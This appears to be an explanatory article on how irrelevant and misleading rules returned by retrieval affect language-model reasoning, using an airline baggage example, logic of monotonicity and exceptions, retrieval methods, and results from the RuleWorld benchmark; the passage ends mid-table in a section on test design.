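# Distractor rules in retrieval-augmented reasoning: how irrelevant and misleading rules affect language models

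## What is a distractor rule, and should it change the answer?

A distractor rule is a rule in a language model's input that isn't needed to derive the correct answer. Language models often work from external rules, such as a tax code, an airline's baggage policy, or a hospital's treatment guidelines. Software searches the collection and copies rules that look relevant into the model's input, and the model reasons from them, sometimes in several steps. The search is better at finding rules with similar wording than rules that apply, so some of the copied rules are distractors. Many are true but irrelevant to the case, while others are false or out of date and lead to a wrong answer if applied.

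Logic gives a fairly clear answer to whether an extra rule should make any difference, but that answer has limits that come up all the time in real rulebooks.

### Where the rules come from

This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed adding an external memory that the model could consult. They did so because models that rely only on their parameters (the numbers set during training) store a good deal of factual knowledge but use it imprecisely, and nobody had a good way to update it. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides the process into retrieval, generation, and the knowledge integration that connects them. For rules, it is more convenient to divide it into four steps.

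1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into a search query.
2. **Search.** A retriever, the search component, ranks the stored rules by their match to the query and returns the top few.
3. **Input.** The system puts those rules, the facts of the case and the question into a single text.
4. **Inference.** The model reads that text and works out the answer.

Distractor rules get in during the search. Any harm they do happens during inference.

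### Facts, rules and derivations

A fact is a statement about a particular case, such as "Ana holds a gold card". A rule is a general conditional, "if X, then Y". The textbook page artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses* gives the barest form:

$$h \leftarrow a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge a_m$$

This reads "h if all of the a's", where the a's are the conditions and h is the conclusion. Rules about people also need variables to stand for whoever the case concerns. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a rule as a pair of sentences with variables, a condition and a conclusion, where every way of filling in the variables that makes the condition true also makes the conclusion true. One of their examples is the rule that if person A likes person B, then person B likes person A. With Mike as A and Jane as B, the fact that Mike likes Jane implies that Jane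 likes Mike.

Sun and colleagues stress that rules differ from instructions. An instruction not to repeat a secret key applies immediately, but a model can apply a rule only after matching its slots to the people and things in the case and checking whether its conditions hold. Distractor rules cause problems at this step because each one is another candidate for matching.

Modus ponens is the inference that applies a rule to facts that satisfy its conditions. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, call one such step a hop. For example, one hop takes "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" and concludes that Fae is a carnivore. A derivation is a series of hops from the facts to the answer, in which later hops use the conclusions of earlier ones. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, draw a derivation as a graph, with arrows from facts to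 the rule whose conditions they satisfy and from that rule to the new fact that follows.

Gold rules are the rules that the correct derivation needs. Sun and colleagues use the term "golden rule" and allow exactly one per question. A derivation with several hops has several gold rules and fails if any of them is missing. The definition is fully clear only when a question has a single derivation, as in Saparov and He's questions. Some questions in Tafjord and colleagues' data have more than 3,000 possible proofs, so a rule can be essential to one proof and absent from another.

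### Ana's bags

Take an airline's assistant that has to say what a passenger, Ana, will pay for her luggage. The facts are that Ana holds a gold card, that she is flying abroad, and that she has two bags to check. Two rules settle the matter:

- **G1.** If someone holds a gold card, that person is a priority member.
- **G2.** If a priority member flies abroad, that member checks two bags free.

The textbook procedure for such problems is forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the first round only G1 applies, and it adds the fact that Ana is a priority member. G2 does not apply yet because only one of its two conditions (flying abroad) holds. In the second round both hold, so G2 adds that Ana checks two bags free. The third round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. Ana has two bags, so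 the fee is zero. This takes two hops, if comparing two bags with an allowance of two counts as arithmetic rather than as another hop.

The textbook slides *Logical agents* include an efficient version of this procedure. Each rule has a counter that starts at its number of conditions (one for G1, two for G2). When the procedure processes a fact, it lowers the counter of every rule that has that fact as a condition, and a rule "fires" when its counter reaches zero. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, so a few dozen surplus rules barely slow such a program.

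### Four distractor rules

Now suppose the retriever returns G1 and G2 together with four other rules:

- **D1.** If a flight leaves more than three hours late, its passengers get meal vouchers.
- **D2.** If a priority member flies domestically, that member checks one bag free.
- **D3.** If someone is a priority member, that person may use the airport lounge.
- **D4.** If a passenger has a second bag to check, the passenger pays 40 dollars for it. (The airline has withdrawn this rule.)

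| Rule | Do its conditions hold for Ana? | Effect on forward chaining | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, meal vouchers | No | Never fires | Irrelevant, unrelated |
| D2, domestic flights | One of two | Counter sticks at one; never fires | Irrelevant, near miss |
| D3, lounge | Yes | Fires in round two; no other rule uses the result | Irrelevant, dead end |
| D4, withdrawn charge | Yes, as written | Fires in round one and adds a 40-dollar charge | Misleading |

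D1 is the mildest case. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) use a test that mixes up to 128 D1 distractors with a four-step chain, "if X0 then X1" and so on up to X4. The distractors have the form "if Y0 then Y1", and their terms are meant never to occur in the chain. The correct answer is "True" however many distractors there are.

D2 is a near miss: it shares words and a condition with a gold rule but does not apply. A reader who overlooks the word "domestically" will allow Ana one free bag and charge her for the other. Test builders can produce near misses mechanically. One of the two methods in *QMFOL* (2026) takes a rule the problem needs and replaces one of its predicates (the properties it mentions) with a new one, which is roughly how G2 becomes D2. Saparov and He start from the conclusion instead. If the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate,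 they might add that no insect is a vertebrate, which mentions the right property but the wrong animal. Near misses deserve their own category partly because *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that, for distracting text in general, accuracy falls as the distractor becomes more similar to the question.

Unlike both of these, D3 applies. Ana is allowed to use the lounge, but that has nothing to do with luggage. Saparov and He use "misleading" for the corresponding step in a model's reasoning, one that starts from premises in the correct proof and reaches a conclusion outside it. In their example, the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, and the model concludes that Fae is a mammal. The label is a little unfortunate, since the step is valid. D3 is true but irrelevant, and "misleading rule" is better kept for rules like D4.

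Forward chaining draws every conclusion it can, including the one about the lounge, and *Logical agents* lists this as its drawback. Backward chaining starts from the goal, which here is to find out whether Ana can check two bags free. G2 would let her do so if she were a priority member, and G1 would make her one, so the conclusion about the lounge is never drawn. But backward chaining doesn't protect against D4, because D4 offers an answer to the same question.

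D4's 40-dollar charge is also only one hop from the facts, while the free bags are two, so a reasoner that stops at the first thing resembling a fee will get the wrong answer. Rules from another airline can also mislead. If a competitor's policy reads "gold-card holders pay 30 dollars a bag" and never names the competitor, Ana meets its conditions as written. A careful reader can rule out an out-of-scope rule if its conditions include the scope, as in D2, but the rule is misleading if they leave it out.

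Researchers draw these boundaries differently, which matters when comparing their results. Sun and colleagues use "noise rules" to mean correct rules from the same domain that do not apply to the question. That includes D1 and D2 but excludes D3, which does apply, and D4, which is no longer correct. They also distinguish two kinds of error. Picking D2 for Ana would be a triggering error, a failure to identify the rule that applies. Picking G2 but still charging her for the second bag would be an execution error.

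A rule set can contain distractors that nobody planted. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, illustrate their test with a small set of facts and rules about four people. Bob is big and round. Big people are rough and rough people are green, so Bob is green, in two hops. Two other rules in the set are distractors for this question. The rule that young and round people are kind does not apply to Bob, because nothing shows that he is young. The rule that round and big people are blue does apply, but it does not help show that he is green.

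Whether a rule is a distractor depends on the question. If the question were whether Ana may use the lounge, D3 would be a gold rule and G2 would be a distractor. A retriever therefore cannot identify a distractor from the rule alone.

### Why irrelevant rules should change nothing

A set of statements entails another statement if the latter is true in every possible world in which all of the former are true. Let $F$ be the facts, $G$ the gold rules and $q$ the answer, so that $F \cup G \models q$ (the symbol $\models$ means "entails"). Then for any further rules $D$ whatsoever:

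$$\text{if } F \cup G \models q, \text{ then } F \cup G \cup D \models q.$$

This property is called monotonicity. It holds because $q$ is true in every world where $F$ and $G$ are true, including those where $D$ is also true. Adding rules can only eliminate worlds. In Ana's case, the lounge rule eliminates the worlds where priority members have no lounge access, and her bags still travel free in the worlds that remain.

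The same conclusion follows from forward chaining, which adds facts and never deletes any. The two-hop derivation remains unchanged wherever D1, D2 and D3 appear relative to G1 and G2, and however many times they are repeated.

*Logical agents* defines a procedure as sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a procedure that never concludes anything is sound. Forward chaining is sound, and for rules of this simple shape it is complete for single facts such as "Ana checks two bags free". A reasoner with both properties gives Ana's fee as zero with or without the three irrelevant rules. By this standard, if a language model gets the fee right from G1 and G2 but wrong once D1, D2 and D3 are added, the model is at fault, because the correct answer hasn't changed.

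### When an added rule should change the answer

Monotonicity protects conclusions that already follow. It has no such hold over answers that rest on the absence of a proof.

In the test by Clark and colleagues, the correct answer to whether Bob is kind is "false" only because nothing proves that he is. This follows from the closed-world assumption, under which anything that cannot be proved counts as false. Adding the rule that big people are young changes the answer to "true", because Bob is big and therefore young, and being both young and round makes him kind. Tafjord and colleagues built versions of the data under both this convention and the open-world one, where an unprovable statement counts as unknown. Under the open-world convention, the same added rule would change the answer from "unknown" to "true". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Non-monotonic Logic" (2001,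 revised 2024) gives an everyday example. A travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and tells the client that there is none. The agent has assumed that the database is complete, and adding one such flight to it would change the answer.

Rules with exceptions behave the same way. If birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, a reasoner can conclude that Tweety flies, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Legal and commercial rules often contain "unless" clauses, and reasoners commonly assume that an exception does not apply until something shows that it does (logic programmers call this negation as failure).

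Suppose the airline had worded G2 differently: a priority member flying abroad checks two bags free *unless the ticket is a basic fare*. Suppose also that Ana bought her ticket in the January sale. Nothing shows that her ticket is a basic fare, so the exception stays out of play and the fee is zero. Then the retriever turns up one more rule:

- **E1.** If a ticket comes from the January sale, it is a basic fare.

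The exception now applies and G2 no longer does, so Ana loses her two free bags. The correct derivation needs E1, so E1 is not a distractor, and a model that still answers "zero" is wrong. Yet E1 looks about as unrelated as the rule on meal vouchers, because it mentions neither bags nor priority members. D2 mentions both, even though it is irrelevant.

So wording is a poor guide, and one has to trace how a rule's conclusion is used. With rules this simple, an added rule can change the answer only if its conclusion is used, directly or through other rules, to settle the question or a condition or exception the question depends on, or if it contradicts something in the derivation. The meal voucher rule does neither, so it cannot change the answer.

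Logics that allow exceptions offer weaker versions of monotonicity, but these do not quite provide a general guarantee that could replace the tracing. Under Cautious Monotony, adding something already derivable loses no conclusions, so it is safe to tell the reasoner that Ana is a priority member. The meal-voucher rule is not derivable, so this principle does not cover it. A stronger principle, Rational Monotony, preserves every conclusion as long as the premises do not support the negation of what is added. It would cover the voucher rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the principle is controversial and credits Robert Stalnaker with a counterexample.

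### When the rules contradict each other

D4 raises a different problem if the note about its withdrawal is missing from the model's input. With the original G2, which has no exception, forward chaining then concludes both that Ana's second bag is free and that it costs 40 dollars. The premises therefore cannot all be true.

Monotonicity still holds here, but it is no longer any comfort. The premises entail a fee of zero just as before, and they also entail a charge of 40 dollars. In fact, as Islam and colleagues point out, in classical logic they entail any statement at all. The definition of entailment asks for truth in every world where the premises hold, and with no such worlds there is nowhere for a statement to fail. The absurdity also has a short derivation:

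1. The second bag is free.
2. So either the second bag is free or Ana owns the airline.
3. But the second bag costs 40 dollars, so it is not free.
4. So Ana owns the airline.

Forward chaining never reaches a conclusion about Ana's airline, because it produces only conclusions that some rule contains. It also doesn't detect the clash, so it returns "true" both when asked whether the second bag is free and when asked whether it costs 40 dollars.

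Pure deduction therefore gives no usable verdict on D4, and people who build tests have to choose one. Clark and colleagues discard inconsistent sets of rules before any model sees them. Islam and colleagues keep them and count "Indeterminate" as the correct response, while conceding that this is a convention of their benchmark and that their prompt never tells the model to answer that way when premises conflict. (How models respond to contradictions in practice is a matter for experiment.)

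When two provisions conflict, lawyers rank them instead of always abstaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several principles for doing so: a more specific rule overrides a more general one, a higher-ranking law overrides a lower one, and a later law overrides an earlier one. Specificity favours G2, since D4 covers every passenger with a second bag and G2 covers only priority members on flights abroad. Applying the later-law principle requires dates. Knowing that the airline withdrew D4 would be the simplest solution, because it would remove the conflict. Dates and withdrawal notices can help only if they are kept with the rule, and a pipeline that stores each rule as a bare sentence discards them.

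Without any ranking, a cautious reasoner can accept only the conclusions that hold under every minimal way of restoring consistency. If the facts about Ana stay fixed, dropping any one of D4, G2 or G1 removes the clash. The second bag is free if D4 is dropped. It costs 40 dollars if G2 is dropped, or if G1 is dropped, because Ana is then no longer a priority member. No fee holds under all three repairs, so the cautious reasoner can't report one. A majority vote among the repairs would pick the 40-dollar fee, which the airline has abolished.

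A language model that reasons soundly ignores irrelevant rules and responds to relevant ones. Testing it with only irrelevant rules is not enough. A model that always told Ana "zero" would pass any test that added only rules about vouchers, domestic flights and lounges, but it would still answer "zero" when the January-sale rule took away her free bags.

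## Why do searches return rules that do not apply?

A search program selects rules by how closely their text resembles the query, because checking whether a rule's conditions hold would require the same reasoning that the rules are retrieved to support. This method works worst when the rule is general, the case is specific, and the reasoning takes more than one step.

### Matching words

The standard word-matching method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s. It scores a rule $d$ against a query $q$ like this:

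$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the rule, $|d|$ is the rule's length, $L$ is the average rule length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The fraction equals exactly 1 for a rule of average length that contains the word once. The score of a one-sentence rule is therefore roughly the sum of the inverse document frequency (idf) weights of the words it shares with the query. Rarer words have higher idf weights. In a book of 10,000 rules, a word that occurs in ten of them weighs about 6.9, and a word that occurs in half of them weighs about 0.7.

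Suppose Ana types "I hold a gold card. What will I pay for my luggage to Tokyo?" and the airline's assistant uses her words as the query. Small words such as "for" barely affect the ranking, and the software treats "hold" and "holds" as the same word. G1, which makes gold-card holders priority members, shares "hold", "gold" and "card" with the query and ranks first. D4, the withdrawn 40-dollar charge, shares "pay" and ranks second. G2 shares none of the query's important words, because it uses "bags" instead of "luggage" and "abroad" instead of "Tokyo". If the assistant fetches two rules, it gets G1 and D4, and the only fee a model can derive from them is the withdrawn 40-dollar charge.

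### Matching meanings

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, is meant to fix this. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers). It is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A rule's score is usually the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. The encoder can put "luggage" close to "bags", so the search may now return G2.

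So does D2, the near miss about domestic flights, which differs from G2 in little more than two words ("domestically" for "abroad" and "one" for "two"). *RIMRULE* (2026), which describes a system that learns rules for tool-using models, also reports that off-the-shelf embeddings struggle with varied wording and with fine distinctions in what rules mean. Its system therefore records the scope of each tool-use rule separately, discards rules whose scope doesn't match the available tools, and then ranks the rest by similarity. An airline could do the same if someone filled in a "domestic or international" field for each rule.

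Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the rankings. A common formula, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each rule by summing $1/(60+\text{rank})$ over the two lists. A rule that both methods rank tenth gets $2/70 \approx 0.029$. A rule that one method ranks first and the other fiftieth scores lower, at $1/61 + 1/110 \approx 0.025$. Fusion therefore favours rules that both methods rank fairly high, which helps with long result lists but can make the top few results worse.

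None of the three methods is clearly best for legal search. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested Korean statutes, the closest of these collections to a rulebook. It found that embedding search consistently beat BM25, because users' questions and statutory language use different words, and that fusing the two slightly lowered recall. On a Chinese collection of court cases, *When Rules Learn* (2026) reports that BM25 had the highest average recall (59%), ahead even of embedding models with extra training on legal text. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) tested passages from decisions of the EU's Court of Justice and found that BM25 beat off-the-shelf embedding models on four of seven measures. Matching words works well between court decisions because they reuse one another's phrases.

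### The second hop

Ana's question has a further difficulty that better synonyms don't solve. The phrase "priority member" ties G2 to her case, but it appears in the conclusion of G1, not in her question or the facts. The case doesn't contain the words that would find G2 until someone has applied G1.

A system can then search again with "priority member" added to the query. G2 now scores well, but D2 contains the same phrase and has the same length, so BM25 gives both rules the same score. D3 (lounge access) scores only slightly lower. The second search therefore retrieves the missing gold rule along with two distractors.

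A single search can bridge the gap if a language model first writes out some reasoning about the question and the search uses that text too. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) tested this on bar-exam questions and questions about housing statutes, which share few words with the passages that answer them. BM25 and small embedding models did poorly on both sets, but adding the model's legal reasoning improved results for every retriever, especially the word-matching ones. For Ana, a model might guess that gold cards confer some priority status with a baggage allowance, and adding that guess to the search would retrieve G2. This relies on the model already having a fair idea of the rules. Another method is to follow explicit references between rules. *Beyond Case Law* also tested a search that uses the links between statutes, and it found relevant articles that embedding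 search had missed. If G2 carried a note pointing to the definition of "priority member" in G1, finding either rule would lead to the other.

### How many rules to fetch

A system that misses a gold rule can fetch more results, and how many it needs depends on how many gold rules the answer requires. If the search finds each needed rule with probability $r$, independently of the others, it finds all $n$ of them with probability $r^n$. With $r = 0.9$ and three rules, that is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so more than a quarter of such questions can't be answered from the returned rules. With eight rules, the probability of finding them all is about 0.43. To find all three rules 90% of the time, the search must find each one about 96.5% of the time.

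Independence is only a convenient assumption. The search finds all three rules 90% of the time if the misses all fall on the same hard questions, and 70% of the time if no two misses fall on the same question. For chains, the figure is probably closer to 70%, since a rule that depends on an earlier conclusion is harder to find.

Longer lists raise $r$, but nearly everything they add is a distractor. A system can also skip the search and put the entire rulebook into the input, so that the model has to pick the right rule itself. The thesis *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) tried this with GPT-4 and a library of model-generated rules. GPT-4 had trouble picking the right rule from a large unstructured library, though it often succeeded when it had at most about ten to choose from. Models have improved a lot since then, and there is now better evidence on how they handle hundreds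 of rules.

### RuleWorld

The most detailed evidence comes from RuleWorld, a benchmark that Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* to test how well models find and use rules from one shared collection of 4.94 million. A program generated the rules from lists of creatures, attributes, actions, places and states. They are deliberately absurd, for example "If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns," so no model can know them from training. Each rule exists both as an English sentence and as a logic formula. The program also removed conflicts, so any harm the distractors do comes from irrelevant rules, not from misleading rules in the sense of D4.

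The 3.37 million questions come in three types. A single-rule question needs one gold rule. A parallel question joins up to four independent sub-questions and needs up to eight gold rules. A multi-hop question needs a chain of up to four hops, and one of these shows the retrieval problem very well: how many muddy livers does the medium duck have after a huge cat believes it? The gold rules are:

1. If A believes B, B will enter royal court.
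2. If A is in royal court, A will be severely depressed.
3. If A is severely depressed, A will get 2 eternal souls.
4. If A is a medium duck, it has 10 muddy livers.
5. If A gains 1 eternal soul, A will get 3 muddy livers.

The answer is $10 + 2 \times 3 = 16$. The question mentions believing, the duck and the livers, so it shares words with rules 1, 4 and 5. It shares no content words with rules 2 and 3, which form the middle of the chain. It also mentions a huge cat, so it will match any rule about what huge cats possess, even though the cat's possessions don't affect the answer.

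Yu and colleagues searched pools of different sizes with BM25, with an embedding model (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) and with a hybrid of the two. Their "Recall@1" needs a warning. It sets the length of the result list to the number of gold rules, so a question with eight gold rules gets eight results. For the English rules they report:

| Rules in the pool | Measure | Embedding | BM25 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
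| 100 | Recall@1 | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | Recall@1 | 36% | 44% | 38% |
| 10,000 | Recall@1 | 22% | 37% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Recall@100 | 70% | 59% | 76% |
| 10,000 | Recall@100 | 46% | 50% | 59% |

Even in a pool of only 100 rules, a search that returns as many results as there are gold rules finds barely half of the gold rules. Embedding search declines most as the pool grows. BM25 declines less on the English sentences, probably because phrases like "muddy livers" are rare. It wouldn't have this advantage in a baggage policy, where every rule mentions bags. On the logic formulas, its Recall@1 at 10,000 rules is just 4%. Hybrid search is always the best method at 100 results but never at the top of the list, as expected from how fusion works.

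In the last row, the best search returns 100 rules from a pool of 10,000 and still misses about two in five gold rules. No question has more than eight gold rules, so at least 92 of the 100 returned are distractors.

### What the search does to the answers

Yu and colleagues then had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, answer the questions. With a pool of 1,000 rules, it scored 28.6% when hybrid search picked 100 rules and 30.3% when all 1,000 went into the input. Each figure has a 95% margin of about 3 points, so the test does not show a clear difference. Hybrid search removed 900 distractors but also lost about a fifth of the gold rules, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Embedding search alone (25.1%) and BM25 alone (21.2%) did worse than no search.

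The same model scored 45.2% when the whole pool was 100 rules and all of them went into the input. That is 17 points higher than when a search chose 100 rules from a pool of 1,000. Missing gold rules could explain the whole gap. Hybrid search found about 78% of them, and at that rate a problem that needs three rules would get all of them less than half the time. The retrieved distractors may also have been harder to ignore than a random sample, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

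Accuracy was lowest on multi-hop questions. With hybrid search over 1,000 rules, Qwen2.5-7B answered 16% of two-hop questions correctly when the rules were in English and none when they were formulas. On longer chains, it never exceeded 2%. Part of the gap with parallel questions comes from scoring, because parallel questions earn partial credit, such as 75% for three correct sub-answers out of four. A multi-hop question has a single answer, so a mistake at any step means no credit.

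Much stronger models also lose accuracy on chains as the pool grows. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 (the April 2026 version) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the complete pool in the input, with no search. Averaged over two, three and four hops, the multi-hop scores were:

| Model | Rule format | 100 rules | 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | English | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | Formulas | 46% | 35% |
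| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 87% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Formulas | 71% | 51% |

With 1,000 rules, both models scored between 80% and 98% on single-rule and parallel questions. They can therefore usually pick the right rule out of a thousand when the question itself points to it, but they do worse when they have to chain rules together.

These scores are imprecise because they come from small samples. Yu and colleagues report drawing ten questions per sub-task for each of five random seeds, or 50 questions for each hop count and rule format. The margin of error is up to 14 points either way for a score from 50 questions, and up to 8 for an average over the three hop counts. The falls of 20 points or more are too big to be chance, but GPT-5.5's fall on formulas might be. A few of the printed scores also don't match the stated sample size. GPT-5.5 has 31.5% on three-hop formulas, but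 50 questions with one answer each can only give multiples of 2%, so some runs must have used a different number of questions.

Yu and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step and set the temperature (the randomness in word choice) to zero for every model but one. But they don't state a reasoning-effort setting, and GPT-5.5 might do much better on a four-hop chain if it could reason at length.

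In the duck example, one model followed the chain correctly as far as the two eternal souls, then stopped because the duck "gets" souls while rule 5 is about an animal that "gains" them. Yu and colleagues count its answer, 10, as an error. The benchmark treats "get" and "gain" as the same and applies rule 5 once per soul, although the rule mentions only one soul. Both conventions are reasonable, but the prompt explains neither. A literal-minded reader could get such chains wrong without being distracted, so the absolute multi-hop scores probably understate how well the models reason. The drop from 100 to 1,000 rules is better evidence, because the conventions are the same at both sizes.

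### With only the gold rules

Yu and colleagues tested three other models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1, with the distractors removed. Given only the gold rules, the models scored between 74% and 90%, averaged over all eleven sub-tasks. With 1,000 rules in the input, they averaged between 46% and 67%.

So removing the surplus rules eliminates a large part of the failure at 1,000 rules, which shows that these models can apply such rules. The comparison doesn't quite measure distraction, though, because removing some 990 rules also makes the input far shorter, and a model might do worse on any long input.

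On the other hand, 10% to 26% of the credit is still missing when no distractor is present and nothing needs finding. Those are failures to apply the rules, including any that come from the "get" and "gain" convention. The average may also hide a bigger problem with chains, since only three of the eleven sub-tasks are multi-hop. If all the errors behind the 90% fell on those three, multi-hop accuracy would be only 63%. Yu and colleagues themselves conclude that the main challenge is both locating rules and applying them, and the figures support that. A perfect retriever would help a great deal and would still leave mistakes. (Whether a model that fails on the full pool has picked the wrong rule, a triggering error, or has misapplied the right one is a separate question that these scores can't settle.)

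### Better search, harder distractors

Better retrievers find more gold rules, but they may not shrink the problem. The irrelevant rules they still return are the ones they scored as most relevant, and these can mislead the language model too.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this for passages from Wikipedia. Their test gives a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tells it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

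$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A distracting effect near 0 means that the model treats the passage as useless, and one near 1 means that it tries to answer anyway. One test question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). A retrieved passage about new dubbed episodes that began there in September 2007 had a distracting effect of 1.0 on all seven models tested. This passage is the factual counterpart of a near-miss rule because it has the right series and channel but the wrong broadcast.

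The irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting on average than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each passage and re-sorts the list, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Jin and colleagues (2024) had similarly found that irrelevant results from strong retrievers cause more mistakes than those from weak ones.

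One weakness of the measure is that a model may ignore the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B, the most distractible model by this measure, often did so whatever the passage contained. But Amiraz and colleagues also checked the measure against ordinary question answering, with the correct passage included in the input. Adding a weakly distracting passage (score below 0.2) lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 81.1% to 80.1%, while a strongly distracting one (above 0.8) lowered it to 75.2%. Across the seven models, strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. The models also largely agreed on which passages were distracting, so the effect depends to a good extent on the passage itself.

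These are passages rather than rules, and the models are from 2024 or earlier, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of text. A search for Ana's baggage rules is far more likely to return D2 than the rule on meal vouchers, and D2 is the one that could mislead a model. Tests that mix gold rules with randomly chosen distractors will therefore tend to be easier for the model than working from a real retriever's results.

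### Searching more than once

If the second hop's rule matches only the conclusion of the first, the natural remedy is to alternate between searching and reasoning. IRCoT, a method from 2023, has the model write one sentence of reasoning, uses that sentence as the next query, and repeats. In a ReAct-style agent, the model determines when to search and what to search for. This should work on the duck question, because once the model has written that the duck is in royal court, the next query can contain the words needed to find rule 2.

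Yu and colleagues tried both with Qwen2.5-7B on a pool of 10,000 rules. Each method could make up to four rounds of searches with the hybrid retriever, at 100 rules per search, and the model answered from the 100 best rules of all the rounds together. The single-search figures come from the same tests:

| Method | Recall@1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One hybrid search | 22% | 19.4% |
| IRCoT | 28% | 20.0% |
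| ReAct | 20% | 18.0% |

IRCoT found somewhat more gold rules and gained almost nothing in accuracy, and ReAct gained on neither count. Yu and colleagues put this down to training: nothing has taught the model to search for what the next step of its reasoning needs. (DynaRule, the trained method they propose in the same work, reached 57% on this pool.)

The set-up suggests two more specific reasons. First, each new query depends on the model's last conclusion, so a model that gets the first hop wrong then searches for rules about a situation that doesn't exist. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers hardly any three-hop questions correctly will often make this mistake. Second, however good the searches are, the model still has to read 100 rules, nearly all of them distractors. It scored only 45% when the whole pool was 100 rules and no search could lose a gold rule, so perfect repeated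 search would have been limited to about the same score.

Both obstacles should be smaller for a stronger model, which makes fewer mistakes and handles 100 rules better. Yu and colleagues tested repeated search only with the 7B model, so their result is evidence against giving a weak reasoner more searches. It does not show how well GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do if they could search RuleWorld step by step.

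## How can a test show that a distractor rule caused the error?

Removing the distractors from RuleWorld also made the input much shorter, so that comparison can't show whether distraction or length caused the errors. A test that separates the two has to repeat the same question several times, changing one thing at a time.

### Four versions of each question

1. **Gold rules only.** The model sees Ana's case with G1 and G2 and nothing else. If it gets the fee wrong here, it is weak at applying rules, and no distractor is to blame.
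2. **Gold rules plus distractors.** The tester mixes in D1, D2 and D3 (vouchers, domestic flights, lounge).
3. **Gold rules plus filler.** Meaningless text of equal length takes the place of the distractors. If accuracy falls as far as it did with the distractors, input length explains the loss.
4. **Distractors without the gold rules.** Nothing in the input now settles the fee, so the model should reply that it can't tell. If it still answers "zero", it has remembered some real airline's policy or guessed, and its correct answers elsewhere are weak evidence that it used the rules.

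The facts, the wording of the question and the positions of the gold rules must stay the same in all four versions, because a change in any of them, including the order of the rules, could also cause the error. Even then, the four versions only show that the distractors did harm as a group. To find out which rule was responsible, the tester can remove them one at a time. The wrong answer can also help identify the rule. If adding D4 changes the answer from "zero" to "40 dollars", the 40 dollars very likely came from D4.

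### What counts as filler

Filler is hard to choose because whitespace may not be neutral. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small open models lost accuracy even when the added text was only whitespace, which suggests that length does harm by itself. But in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice exam questions with different kinds of filler, up to a total of 4,096 tokens (word pieces), and the kind of filler mattered. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with ordinary neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. It scored 53.9% when the filler was hidden from its attention but still counted toward the length.

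Liu therefore recommends visible neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence, rather than whitespace. The evidence comes from small models, and whitespace may not affect large ones at all, but visible text is safer. RuleArena, a benchmark built on real-world rules, also has a filler control.

A test of rules should also report irrelevant and misleading distractors separately, because an average over both can hide a large difference. In Liu's main test, a model must find the code in a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", which is hidden in a longer text. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when the text contained other statements in the same format but none of them was about the river. When at least one gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 25% and 52%, depending on the model.

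### An invented example

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions in all four versions. It gets 180 right with the gold rules alone, 174 with filler added, 140 with distractors added, and 12 with the distractors alone.

The 20 questions the model missed with only the gold rules are failures to apply rules. Adding filler lowered its score by 6 answers, or 3 percentage points. Adding distractors instead lowered it by 40 answers, or 20 points, so length doesn't explain 17 points of that loss. Memory and guessing can't explain much of the model's success, since it got only 12 questions right without the gold rules.

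### Which answers changed

The drop from 180 to 140 leaves out something the tester already knows, which is how each question fared in both versions:

| | Right with distractors | Wrong with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with gold rules only** | 136 | 44 |
| **Wrong with gold rules only** | 4 | 16 |

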